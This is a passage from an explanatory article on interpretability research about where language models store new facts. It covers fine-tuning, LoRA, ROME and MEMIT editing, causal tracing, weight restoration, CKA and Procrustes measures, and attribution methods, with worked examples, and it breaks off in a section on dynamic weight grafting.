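# Training data, training method and where language models store new knowledge

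## What does it mean for new knowledge to land in part of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its knowledge of the world, such as the fact that Paris is in France, is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Developers often train a finished model further to add facts newer than its original data, correct factual errors, or remove knowledge that could do harm. This changes some of the weights, but it is not obvious which ones or what determines this. The question of where a fact is stored also has more than one meaning.

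### Inside a transformer

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar processing blocks called layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The layers then revise those vectors in order. In Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the largest has 126 layers. Early layers are near the input, and late layers are near the output.

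Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between positions in the text. At each token it scores how relevant the earlier tokens are and brings in information from them in proportion to those scores, so that in "The capital of France is" the last position can draw on what earlier layers computed at "France". The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) handles each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size:

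MLP(x) = g(x · W_in) · W_out

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular interpretation of this formula as a kind of lookup. Each column of W_in detects a pattern in the incoming vector, and the matching row of W_out is what the MLP contributes when that pattern appears. This is one reason researchers so often look for facts in MLPs. Another is that MLPs hold about two-thirds of a model's weights, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), so facts scattered at random would mostly end up there anyway.

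The vector at each position passes through every layer, and each attention part and MLP takes it as input and adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. After layer 10, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the first ten layers have added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which a model's components communicate across layers and positions. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a late layer can use something that a very early one added. Several layers can also each contribute part of the same answer, so a fact need not be stored in a single place. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

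A language model computes its activations, which include the residual stream and the values inside its MLPs, afresh for each text and then discards them. Only the weights persist from one text to the next, so new knowledge has to be stored there if it is to last, though researchers often look for it by measuring activations.

### How training changes the weights

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge. The model works through a huge body of text (15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3) and predicts the next token at each position. A single number, the loss, measures how badly it did. For each weight, the training program computes a gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small way in the direction that lowers the loss:

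new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The program repeats this many times on fresh text, without anyone assigning facts to layers. It corrects each weight separately, by an amount that depends on how strongly that weight affects the loss at that moment.

Full fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more specific dataset and can change every weight. But much fine-tuning teaches style or format and hardly any facts. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the dominant view is that fine-tuning on example answers mostly brings out abilities the model already had. Anyone studying where a model stores new knowledge therefore has to check that the knowledge is new to the model. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) count a fact as unknown if the model never gives the right answer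 under any of several different prompts.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way to fine-tune. It freezes an original weight matrix W0 and trains only an addition to it:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank r, which is usually small. Full fine-tuning of W0 trains d × k numbers, while LoRA trains r × (d + k), a count given in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026). One MLP matrix in Llama 3 8B measures 14,336 by 4,096, so it has 58,720,256 weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 147,456 numbers, about 0.25% as many.

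The product BA is still a full-size matrix, so those few numbers can change all 58.7 million weights at once, but only in a restricted pattern. LoRA also changes only the matrices the developer chooses. Pletenev and colleagues applied it only to the MLP matrices, at rank 1. Llama 3.1 8B has three such matrices in each of its 32 layers, which gives about 1.8 million trainable numbers. Training these was enough for the model to learn all of 500 unknown facts, and 98% of 3,000. The attention weights did not change during training, so they cannot have stored those facts.

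A LoRA adapter can store only a limited amount of knowledge. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught two models of about 8 billion weights made-up phone numbers and deliberately false facts. Adapters with higher ranks stored more, but at any fixed rank performance fell as the number of items grew.

Knowledge editing makes a direct, targeted change to the weights to update just a few facts, such as the city where a company has its headquarters. The editor usually has to choose a layer first. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients to choose it, favoring layers where both the old fact and its replacement have a large effect. Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. The developer supplies a forget set, which is data containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which is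 data containing the knowledge to keep. Further training sometimes brings the removed knowledge back, which researchers call relearning.

Where knowledge is stored may matter for removing it, because a developer who deletes the weights behind a dangerous fact also loses whatever else those weights do. It may also matter for making edits last, because later training can overwrite them. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, were retained least when later training centered on the edited layer.

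### Three meanings of "where"

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model that Ada Marlow, an invented chemist, was born in Tromsø. Where is that fact now?

One answer is that new knowledge lands in the weights that changed most during training. A researcher can find them by comparing the weights before and after training, without running the model. But the same training may also have changed the model's tone or the length of its answers, and the comparison doesn't show which changes store the new knowledge. A large change in a weight may also have little effect on the output.

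Where a fact lands can also mean the weights without which the model loses it. To find them, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting some weights back to their old values and asking the model again where Marlow was born. This meaning is the closest to what someone who wants to remove the fact needs to know. Causal tracing is a related method that looks for the parts that matter by restoring single activations in a corrupted run.

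The fact's location can also mean the layer at which a researcher can read it from the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the birthplace from the activations at one layer. A simpler tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final output matrix to the activations at an earlier layer. Both tools find places the information passes through, which can be far from the weights that put it there. If the MLP in layer 10 writes "Tromsø" into the residual stream, a probe may well find it at layers 11, 12 and 13 too.

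There is decent evidence that these locations can differ. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained over a thousand models from twelve starting models. The weights changed most in the layers toward the output, but gains in accuracy correlated best with the amount of change about 60% of the way up the stack. This correlation doesn't show that the middle layers caused the gains.

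Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, came closer to testing cause and effect. They fully fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering, then estimated which components drove performance on each task. As a check, they corrupted the connections they had identified, which hurt performance much more than corrupting the same number at random. The important components were mostly outside the layers that had changed most. This result is only suggestive for facts, because the training taught tasks (even the questions came with a passage containing the answer) and the study measured changes in attention patterns and activations, not in weights.

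The difference between what a probe can read from a layer and what the model needs from it is better documented. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may never use a property that a probe finds, and that a flexible enough probe can score well on noise. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that influenced the count even though a probe could barely read it there. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the activations for the same objects, but those activations had no influence on the answer.

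The most telling experiment on newly learned facts is by Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They taught models obscure biomedical facts and then asked questions that required chaining two of them, such as which drug targets the protein found in a given tissue. Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the single facts but answered only 12.4% of the chained questions. Dai and colleagues then copied the model's own activations for the entity in the question from one layer to another, which adds no new information, and accuracy rose to 50.4%. This is an upper bound, since they chose the most effective layer for the copying after seeing the results. Still, in many cases the model had the information at a layer where its reasoning didn't use it. Using a fact may therefore require weights beyond those needed to recite it.

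### Why the data need not fix the location

Where new knowledge lands could depend on the training data, the training method or the starting model. The data could matter because facts about proteins and facts about celebrities might use different parts of the model. The method includes the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA, the learning rate, and which weights are frozen. The starting model includes both its architecture and its weights before the new training began.

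Training examples specify only what a model should output, and many settings of its weights can produce the same output, so the examples alone don't determine where the model stores new knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues give a simple case, a network that multiplies its input by a matrix W1 and then by a matrix W2. Rotating the result of W1 and undoing the rotation inside W2 changes the weights but leaves every output exactly the same. The nonlinear function inside a real MLP rules out most such rotations, but shuffling the columns of W_in and the rows of W_out to match still leaves the MLP's outputs unchanged.

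A model with two weights can illustrate how training arrives at one of many equivalent settings. Let the output be y = w2 · w1 · x, where w1 stands for an early layer and w2 for a late one. The weights start at w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.5, so the input x = 1 gives an output of 1. The new "fact" is that this output should be 2, and the loss is half the squared error. Any pair of weights whose product is 2 fits the fact perfectly, such as 2 and 1, 4 and 0.5, or 1 and 2.

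The gradient for w1 is the error times w2, so −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. For w2 it is the error times w1, so −1 × 2 = −2. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 therefore takes w1 to 2.05 and w2 to 0.70. To first order, the change in w1 adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the output and the change in w2 adds 2 × 0.20 = 0.4. About 94% of the new learning comes from the late weight. (The output in fact rises by 0.435; the extra 0.01 comes from both weights moving together.)

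The split shifts when the method or the starting weights change:

| What happens | w1 | w2 | Output after the step | First-order share from w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, rate 0.1 | 2 → 2.05 | 0.5 → 0.70 | 1.435 | 94% |
| Equal step of 0.1 on both weights | 2 → 2.10 | 0.5 → 0.60 | 1.26 | 80% |
| Gradient step with w2 frozen | 2 → 2.05 | 0.5 | 1.025 | 0% |
| Gradient step, starting values swapped | 0.5 → 0.70 | 2 → 2.05 | 1.435 | 6% |

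The equal step resembles the first step taken by Adam, a very common training algorithm. If w2 is frozen, only w1 can change, and it would have to rise to 4 to fit the fact. Gradient masking applies a similar idea to large models by restricting the updates from chosen examples to designated weights.

Swapping the starting values makes the learning land at the other end of the network, even though the swapped model gets the same example and the same training method as the original. Before training, the two models give exactly the same output for every input.

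More training does not remove this effect. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a slightly more general version of this model exactly. With equal learning rates and very small steps, the difference between the squares of the two weights stays constant. Here that difference is 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, so training ends near w1 = 2.15 and w2 = 0.93. If the starting weights are swapped, the final weights are swapped too. Using different learning rates for the two layers changes which quantity stays constant and therefore where training ends, so this is another way the training method affects the result.

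The example also shows that which weights a fact "needs" depends on the test, and that a weight can be essential to a fact without having changed much to store it. After the first gradient step, restoring w2 to 0.5 drops the output to 1.025 and undoes nearly all the learning, while restoring w1 to 2 leaves the output at 1.40. By that test, the fact is in w2. But setting either weight to zero makes the output zero, so by a test that deletes weights, the fact needs both equally.

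Real networks are much more complicated, but some of this still applies to them. The late weight got the larger gradient because it was small and the other weight was large. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) reports a similar tendency in actual fine-tuning, where the weights with large gradients are typically small, except in the final classification layer.

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, ran something close to the equal-step test. In 189 of 190 runs with common training setups, activations changed more in layers nearer the output. Billa then rescaled the updates so that every layer's weights moved by the same fraction of their own size, which would split the learning in half in the two-weight model. With next-token prediction, the tilt toward the output vanished in one small model, Pythia-160m, and grew steeper in another, OPT-125m. Unequal step sizes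 could therefore explain the tilt in Pythia but not in OPT, which suggests that the pattern depends on the starting model as well as the training method. The two designs differed less in models of 1.3 to 1.4 billion weights, so the contrast may not apply to the largest models.

The two-weight model understates how much the data can affect where new knowledge lands. Changing the target from 2 to 3 doubles the error and both steps, so the first-order split stays at 94%. The example can affect how far the weights move, but not how the change is split between them. In a transformer, different texts produce different attention patterns and activate different parts of each MLP, so an example can have large gradients for some weights and almost none for others.

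## How do researchers find where a fact is stored?

Researchers infer where a fact is stored from interventions, from how much the model changed during training, or from gradients, because they can't look the fact up directly in the model's weights.

The best-known method is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to argue that GPT-2 XL stores facts in the MLPs of its middle layers. The model had learned these facts in pretraining, so the result is only indirect evidence about where models store newly learned facts.

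### Causal tracing on one sentence

Causal tracing compares three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should complete with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves all its activations. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced this sentence, and the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in this run.

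In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle" and leaves the other tokens unchanged. Those other tokens still indicate that the sentence is about a city, but the noise obscures which building it names. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.

The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the activation with its saved clean value. The later layers then carry on as usual. The effect of that activation is how much of the answer comes back:

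effect = P("Seattle" with one clean activation) − P("Seattle" in the corrupted run)

If restoring one activation raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.301, its effect would be 0.3. Researchers repeat this for every token and layer to map where the information needed for the answer was present.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring activations helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject's name (the end of "Needle") in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. Restoring the residual stream at that last subject token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

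They then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. But they restored ten neighboring layers at once to get these figures, because restoring the output of any single MLP had almost no effect. So even in the original experiment, the answer seemed to build up over many layers.

Another test supports a special role for the middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored a clean activation at the subject's last token but froze the MLPs there at their corrupted outputs. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those in higher layers mostly kept it. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output its properties, which attention in later layers copies to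 the end of the prompt.

This is an average, and individual facts can differ from it. The token that mattered for recalling the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player" was "Windows", and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". The peak also falls at different layers in different models. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, attention in the first few layers had a more visible effect than in GPT-2 XL, and Meng and colleagues thought attention might play a larger part in storing facts in GPT-J.

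### Writing a fact into one matrix

Causal tracing changes activations, so it can't show directly that the middle MLPs' weights store anything. Meng and colleagues therefore built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether they could write a new fact into one of these MLPs.

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The key k is the vector just after the MLP's nonlinear function, and the value v is the MLP's output, so Wk = v. To edit the model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that makes the model answer "Paris".

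For the key k\*, ROME runs a set of short random texts that end in the subject's name and averages the vectors inside the chosen MLP at the last token. For the value v\*, it uses gradient descent to search for an output of that MLP that makes "Paris" likely, with a penalty for changing how the model would complete "Space Needle is a". This search doesn't change any weights. The edit itself then takes one step:

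W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that the layer normally receives. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. The formula solves a constrained least-squares problem, making k\* return exactly v\* while changing the values of existing keys as little as possible in total squared error. The old matrix W already minimizes the error on the existing keys, so the only new term comes from the constraint, and (W_new − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update, and requiring W_new k\* = v\* determines Λ.

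A case with two numbers per vector shows what C does:

- W is the identity matrix, so every key returns itself.
- The Space Needle's key is k\* = (1, 1), which now returns (1, 1), and it should return v\* = (1, 6). The missing part is (0, 5).
- C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ordinary text uses the first direction much more heavily than the second.
- C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), and its product with k\* is 1.25. So Λ = (0, 5) / 1.25 = (0, 4).
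- The change to W has rows (0, 0) and (1, 4), which makes the rows of W_new (1, 0) and (1, 5).

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, 6), as required, but it also changes what other keys return. The key (1, 0), which lies in the heavily used direction, now returns (1, 1), a shift of 1. The key (0, 1) returns (0, 5), a shift of 4. Without C, both would have shifted by 2.5. ROME uses C to put more of the change in the direction that is rare in ordinary text.

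The update has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update. Meng and colleagues tested it on thousands of false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also taught the new answer, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

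On average, ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were also largest. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, which fits poorly with the idea that a fact has a precise location.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

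ROME edits one fact at a time in one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT edits thousands of facts together and divides each change among several layers. For GPT-J, the researchers used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8.

MEMIT first searches for a vector z that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the residual stream h at layer 8, at the subject's last token. It then works upward from layer 3. Each layer l supplies a fraction of the gap that remains:

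share for layer l = (z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If the gap is 12 units and every layer supplies its full share, each adds 2 units. MEMIT recomputes the activations after changing each layer, because a change to one layer alters the input to the next.

Within a layer, one update covers all the facts:

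change to W = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R holds the parts of their values that the old matrix does not return. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, but includes a setting for how strongly to protect the old facts. ROME fits its single new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT allows small errors on both new and old facts. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave 96.7% of the new answers, and 89.7% when Meng and colleagues rephrased the prompts. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it gave 21.0% of the new answers.

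The same fact can therefore go into one matrix or six, depending on the editing method. Here the method rather than the data determines the location, although the editor chose the layers in advance.

### Does tracing predict where edits work?

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the layers that tracing identifies. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. Those averages can agree even if tracing an individual fact doesn't help predict where to edit it, so Hase and colleagues compared the results for each fact.

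Researchers took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly. For each one, they traced the MLPs, restoring five neighboring layers at a time, and scored each layer by its largest effect at any token. The layers with the strongest effects varied a lot from fact to fact. For many facts, the effect peaked well outside the range that MEMIT edits, at layers such as 16 to 20.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, separately at nine layers from the first to the last. They measured success as the share of the possible gain in probability that the edit achieved:

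rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.90 gets a rewrite score of about 0.90. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

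They also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7% and the tracing effect 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, which is 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

Part of this contrast is probably a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the layer variable may mostly separate the last layer from the rest, leaving almost no variation for tracing to explain. But tracing added only 2.4 percentage points even on rephrased prompts, where the layer explained just 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success.

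Replacing a fact may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds. They made each kind of edit with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and by fine-tuning one or five layers with a cap on how much each weight could change.

| Editing problem | What the edit tries to do | Variation explained by layer alone | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
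| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer from the corrupted run | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Get the true answer despite noise on the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

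Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing itself and has little practical use. The result for erasure is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is should help most when the aim is to get rid of it. (Making one short answer unlikely is still much easier than unlearning a whole body of knowledge, so this doesn't settle whether localization helps there.)

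The finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it can't be explained by facts being too spread out for the choice of layer to matter. The main limits are that neither model had more than 6 billion weights and that all the facts were simple, with short answers.

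### Why tracing and editing disagree

One explanation is that causal tracing finds where information flows, which may not be where the weights store it. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 can bring back "Seattle" even if the weights that supplied it are in layer 5. Hase and colleagues restored MLP outputs, which narrows the location, but an MLP may also be passing on or sharpening information from an earlier layer. They concluded that tracing and editing address different questions, and that tracing can still give correct answers to the question it addresses. Weight grafting comes closer to testing storage, because it moves weights from one model to another instead of activations from one run to another.

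The other explanation is that edits at many different layers can override the same fact. In Hase and colleagues' words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Layers add to the residual stream, so if the original weights contribute 3 units toward "Seattle", an edit elsewhere that contributes 8 toward "Paris" will outweigh them. The old weights would still be there, and the edited model might still contain the original fact even though it no longer outputs it. This explanation predicts ROME's high scores at almost every layer.

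These explanations are compatible, and both are probably true. Hase and colleagues did see a problem with the second. Later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the stream. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, for the finding that layers can trade places with little change in behavior. Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both findings could be right if models tolerate small rearrangements but not large ones.

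Parts of the original work are still defensible. If any middle MLP can store any fact, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, then differences between facts shouldn't predict the best layer to edit. Tracing also pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues accept this, though they note that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence. But tracing is still not a sound way to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact.

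The argument from successful edits has since become weaker too. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units in the attention part of each layer). Following earlier work, they used probes to find the 16 heads most associated with truthful answers. A simple edit to those heads' activations made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads had much less effect.

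That result is weaker evidence that the 16 heads are special than it looks. When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training with no restriction on heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had stood out in the probes.

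This was a general tendency in attention heads rather than a fact in an MLP, so the numbers may not carry over, but the reasoning does. A location can look special because the editing method happens to suit it, and even a perfect edit in one place doesn't show that the same edit would fail elsewhere.

### How far the weights moved

The simplest way to look for where fine-tuning stored new facts is to check which weights changed most, but much of that change may have nothing to do with the facts.

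In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of fine-tuning by undoing some of its changes to the weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 240 or 1,920 questions about places, sorted into five groups by how well the model already knew the answers. They then ranked the weights by relative change (the size of the change divided by the size of the original weight) and restored the top-ranked ones to their original values.

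Restoring the top 20% of weights in the five models trained on 1,920 questions improved all of them on new questions about the same topics. The model that had trained on unfamiliar facts gained most, from 45.0% to 54.8%. These weights accounted for about 92% of the total relative change, which is the basis for the paper's claim that up to 90% of the updates did not improve the model's knowledge.

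The 90% figure refers to relative change, not to the share of weights that could go back to their old values. Restoring 60% of the weights reduced every model's accuracy to below 4%. The figure also doesn't mean that 90% of the absolute movement was useless, because relative change exaggerates what happens to tiny weights. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has a relative change of 2, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.11 has a relative change of only 0.1, though it moved 50 times as far.

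Restoration didn't always help, either. After training on 240 well-known facts, restoring 20% of the weights cut accuracy from 54.0% to 46.5%. Most of these tests also measured knowledge the model had before fine-tuning, so the gains may mainly come from repairing damage to that knowledge. Accuracy on the unfamiliar facts used in training is the most relevant measure of new knowledge. With 1,920 such facts, it fell from 16.6% before restoration to 15.2% after. The drop is small, and the model had learned few of these facts, but the main result was a gain. The weights that changed most may have stored some of the new facts.

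Ye and colleagues also restored weights four layers at a time. In one model, undoing the changes in the first four layers lowered accuracy from about 59% to 3%, while restoring any group of layers in the middle changed almost nothing. Many of the facts were already stored in the original model, so the drop does not show that fine-tuning put them in the first four layers. Fine-tuning also adapted the model to a new question format, and the restored early layers may have stopped working with that format or with the later layers. In a model trained on a different group of facts, restoring the first four layers lowered accuracy by less than 6 points.

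### How far the activations moved

Researchers can also compare a layer's activations before and after training. They run the same texts through both models and put the activations into two tables, X and Y, with one row per text and one column per number in the activation vector. They then shift each column so its average is zero.

Two networks can represent the same information in rotated coordinates, so the common measures ignore rotation. Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

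distance² = the smallest value of ‖X − YR‖² over all rotations and reflections R

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and researchers usually scale both tables to a total of 1 first. CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, compares which texts have similar activations in each model. Its simplest version is:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

A CKA of 1 means that the two tables match apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

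CKA and Procrustes distance can both miss a small change that matters. Suppose a layer's activations vary in two unrelated directions. The first has a hundred times as much variance as the second, and the second carries people's birthplaces. If fine-tuning wipes out the second direction, CKA is still 0.99995, and the squared Procrustes distance is about 0.01, on a scale where unrelated tables score 2. Procrustes distance is more sensitive here, but both values are close to what they would be if nothing had changed, even though the model has lost every birthplace.

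Comparing activations before and after training can also make an unimportant change look important, or make a change appear to come from the wrong layer. If training alters only the weights of layer 5, the activations in later layers will usually change as well. A new tone or answer format can also change activations much more than a new fact does. This may help explain the mismatch that Li and colleagues found between the layers that changed most and the components that mattered.

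Both measures ignore rotation, so they stay the same if fine-tuning rotates one layer's activations and leaves the later layers as they were. The later layers, however, may no longer be able to use the rotated activations.

### Attribution scores

An attribution score estimates how much each weight or neuron contributes to an answer, often from gradients. (A neuron here is one of the numbers inside an MLP, between its two matrices.) These scores take much less computation than testing each part separately, but a part can contribute to an answer without storing the fact.

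In the two-weight model y = w2 · w1 · x, w1 was 2.05 and w2 was 0.70 after one training step, and about 94% of the new learning had come from w2. A common score multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. This gives 2.05 × 0.70 for w1 and 0.70 × 2.05 for w2, so the two weights get the same score even though most of the learning came from w2.

Attribution methods can also disagree with tracing. When Meng and colleagues applied an attribution method, integrated gradients, to facts they had traced, the resulting maps were scattered, and neither the subject's last token nor the middle MLPs stood out. They saw this as a weakness of the gradient method, but it could equally be a reason to doubt tracing, since nobody knew where the facts were actually stored.

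Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested localization methods by choosing the storage location themselves. They picked a small random set of neurons and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model had memorized a sentence about something that became well known in 2021, after the model's training data ended. They repeated this for 156 sentences and checked how many of the chosen neurons each of five localization methods could find. All five showed some ability to find them. The best was Hard Concrete, which is adapted from network pruning and learns which neurons a model can do without.

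Their second test used passages that models had memorized during pretraining, whose true location in the model is unknown. They switched off the neurons each method picked for a passage and checked what the model could still recite. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete made the model forget 57.7% of the target passage's tokens on average, but it also damaged the model's memory of other passages. None of the five methods could erase one passage without affecting others, so the neurons these methods found were important for recalling the passage but not specific to it.

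The methods ranked in the same order on both tests, which is encouraging. Still, finding neurons that a researcher has trained in isolation may be easier than finding a memory that formed while every weight could change. Chang and colleagues searched only the MLPs, so they could not have found anything stored in attention.

Studies of memorized text suggest that the choice of method matters. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) used gradients to compare memorized paragraphs with others and found memorization spread over many layers and components, though one attention head in a low layer stood out. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts this with a later study in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced verbatim recall while preserving performance.

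A model may not store a fact in any dedicated place. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that models rebuild memorized passages from features they use for language in general, which would explain why removing a passage tends to damage other abilities. A model has much more opportunity to do this with a whole paragraph than with a single fact, such as a person's birthplace, so isolated facts could still be more localized.

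Agreement between attribution methods can't establish where a fact is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that treating one method's answer as the truth when judging another is circular. They avoid the problem by choosing the storage location before training.

### What each measure can establish

| Measure | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
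| Causal tracing | Which activations carry enough information to bring an answer back | Which weights supplied that information, or which layer is best to edit |
| Successful edit | That a change in this place is enough to alter the answer | That the old fact was there, or that other places wouldn't work as well |
| Size of weight change | Where training moved the weights | Which of the changes store the new fact |
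| Restoring old weights | Whether the model's performance depends on a set of changes | Whether a loss comes from missing facts or from old and new weights that don't fit together |
| Procrustes distance and CKA | How much a layer's overall pattern of activations changed, ignoring rotation | Whether one fact changed, or which layer caused the change |
| Attribution scores | Which parts probably contribute to an answer | Whether those parts store it, or are specific to it |

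## Where do facts learned in ordinary fine-tuning end up?

In ordinary fine-tuning, unlike in knowledge editing, nobody chooses which layer will store a new fact. The best evidence on where new facts end up comes from two groups of researchers who copied, froze or reset weights and then asked the model questions. Both groups found that new facts are stored in at least two places. The model uses one while it reads the name of the person or thing the fact is about, and the other, in its late layers, just before it answers.

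### Copying weights instead of activations

*Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, introduced a method called dynamic weight grafting. The researcher runs the original model on a prompt, swaps in chosen weights from a fine-tuned copy at chosen tokens, and restores the original weights before the next token. The swap can cover every layer or just one matrix.

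For the prompt "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", a researcher could use the fine-tuned weights at "Brad Pitt" and "with" and the original weights at the four words between them. Attention at "with" can still draw on what the model computed at the earlier tokens. If the model names the co-star from the training data, fine-tuned weights at those two places were enough to produce the answer.

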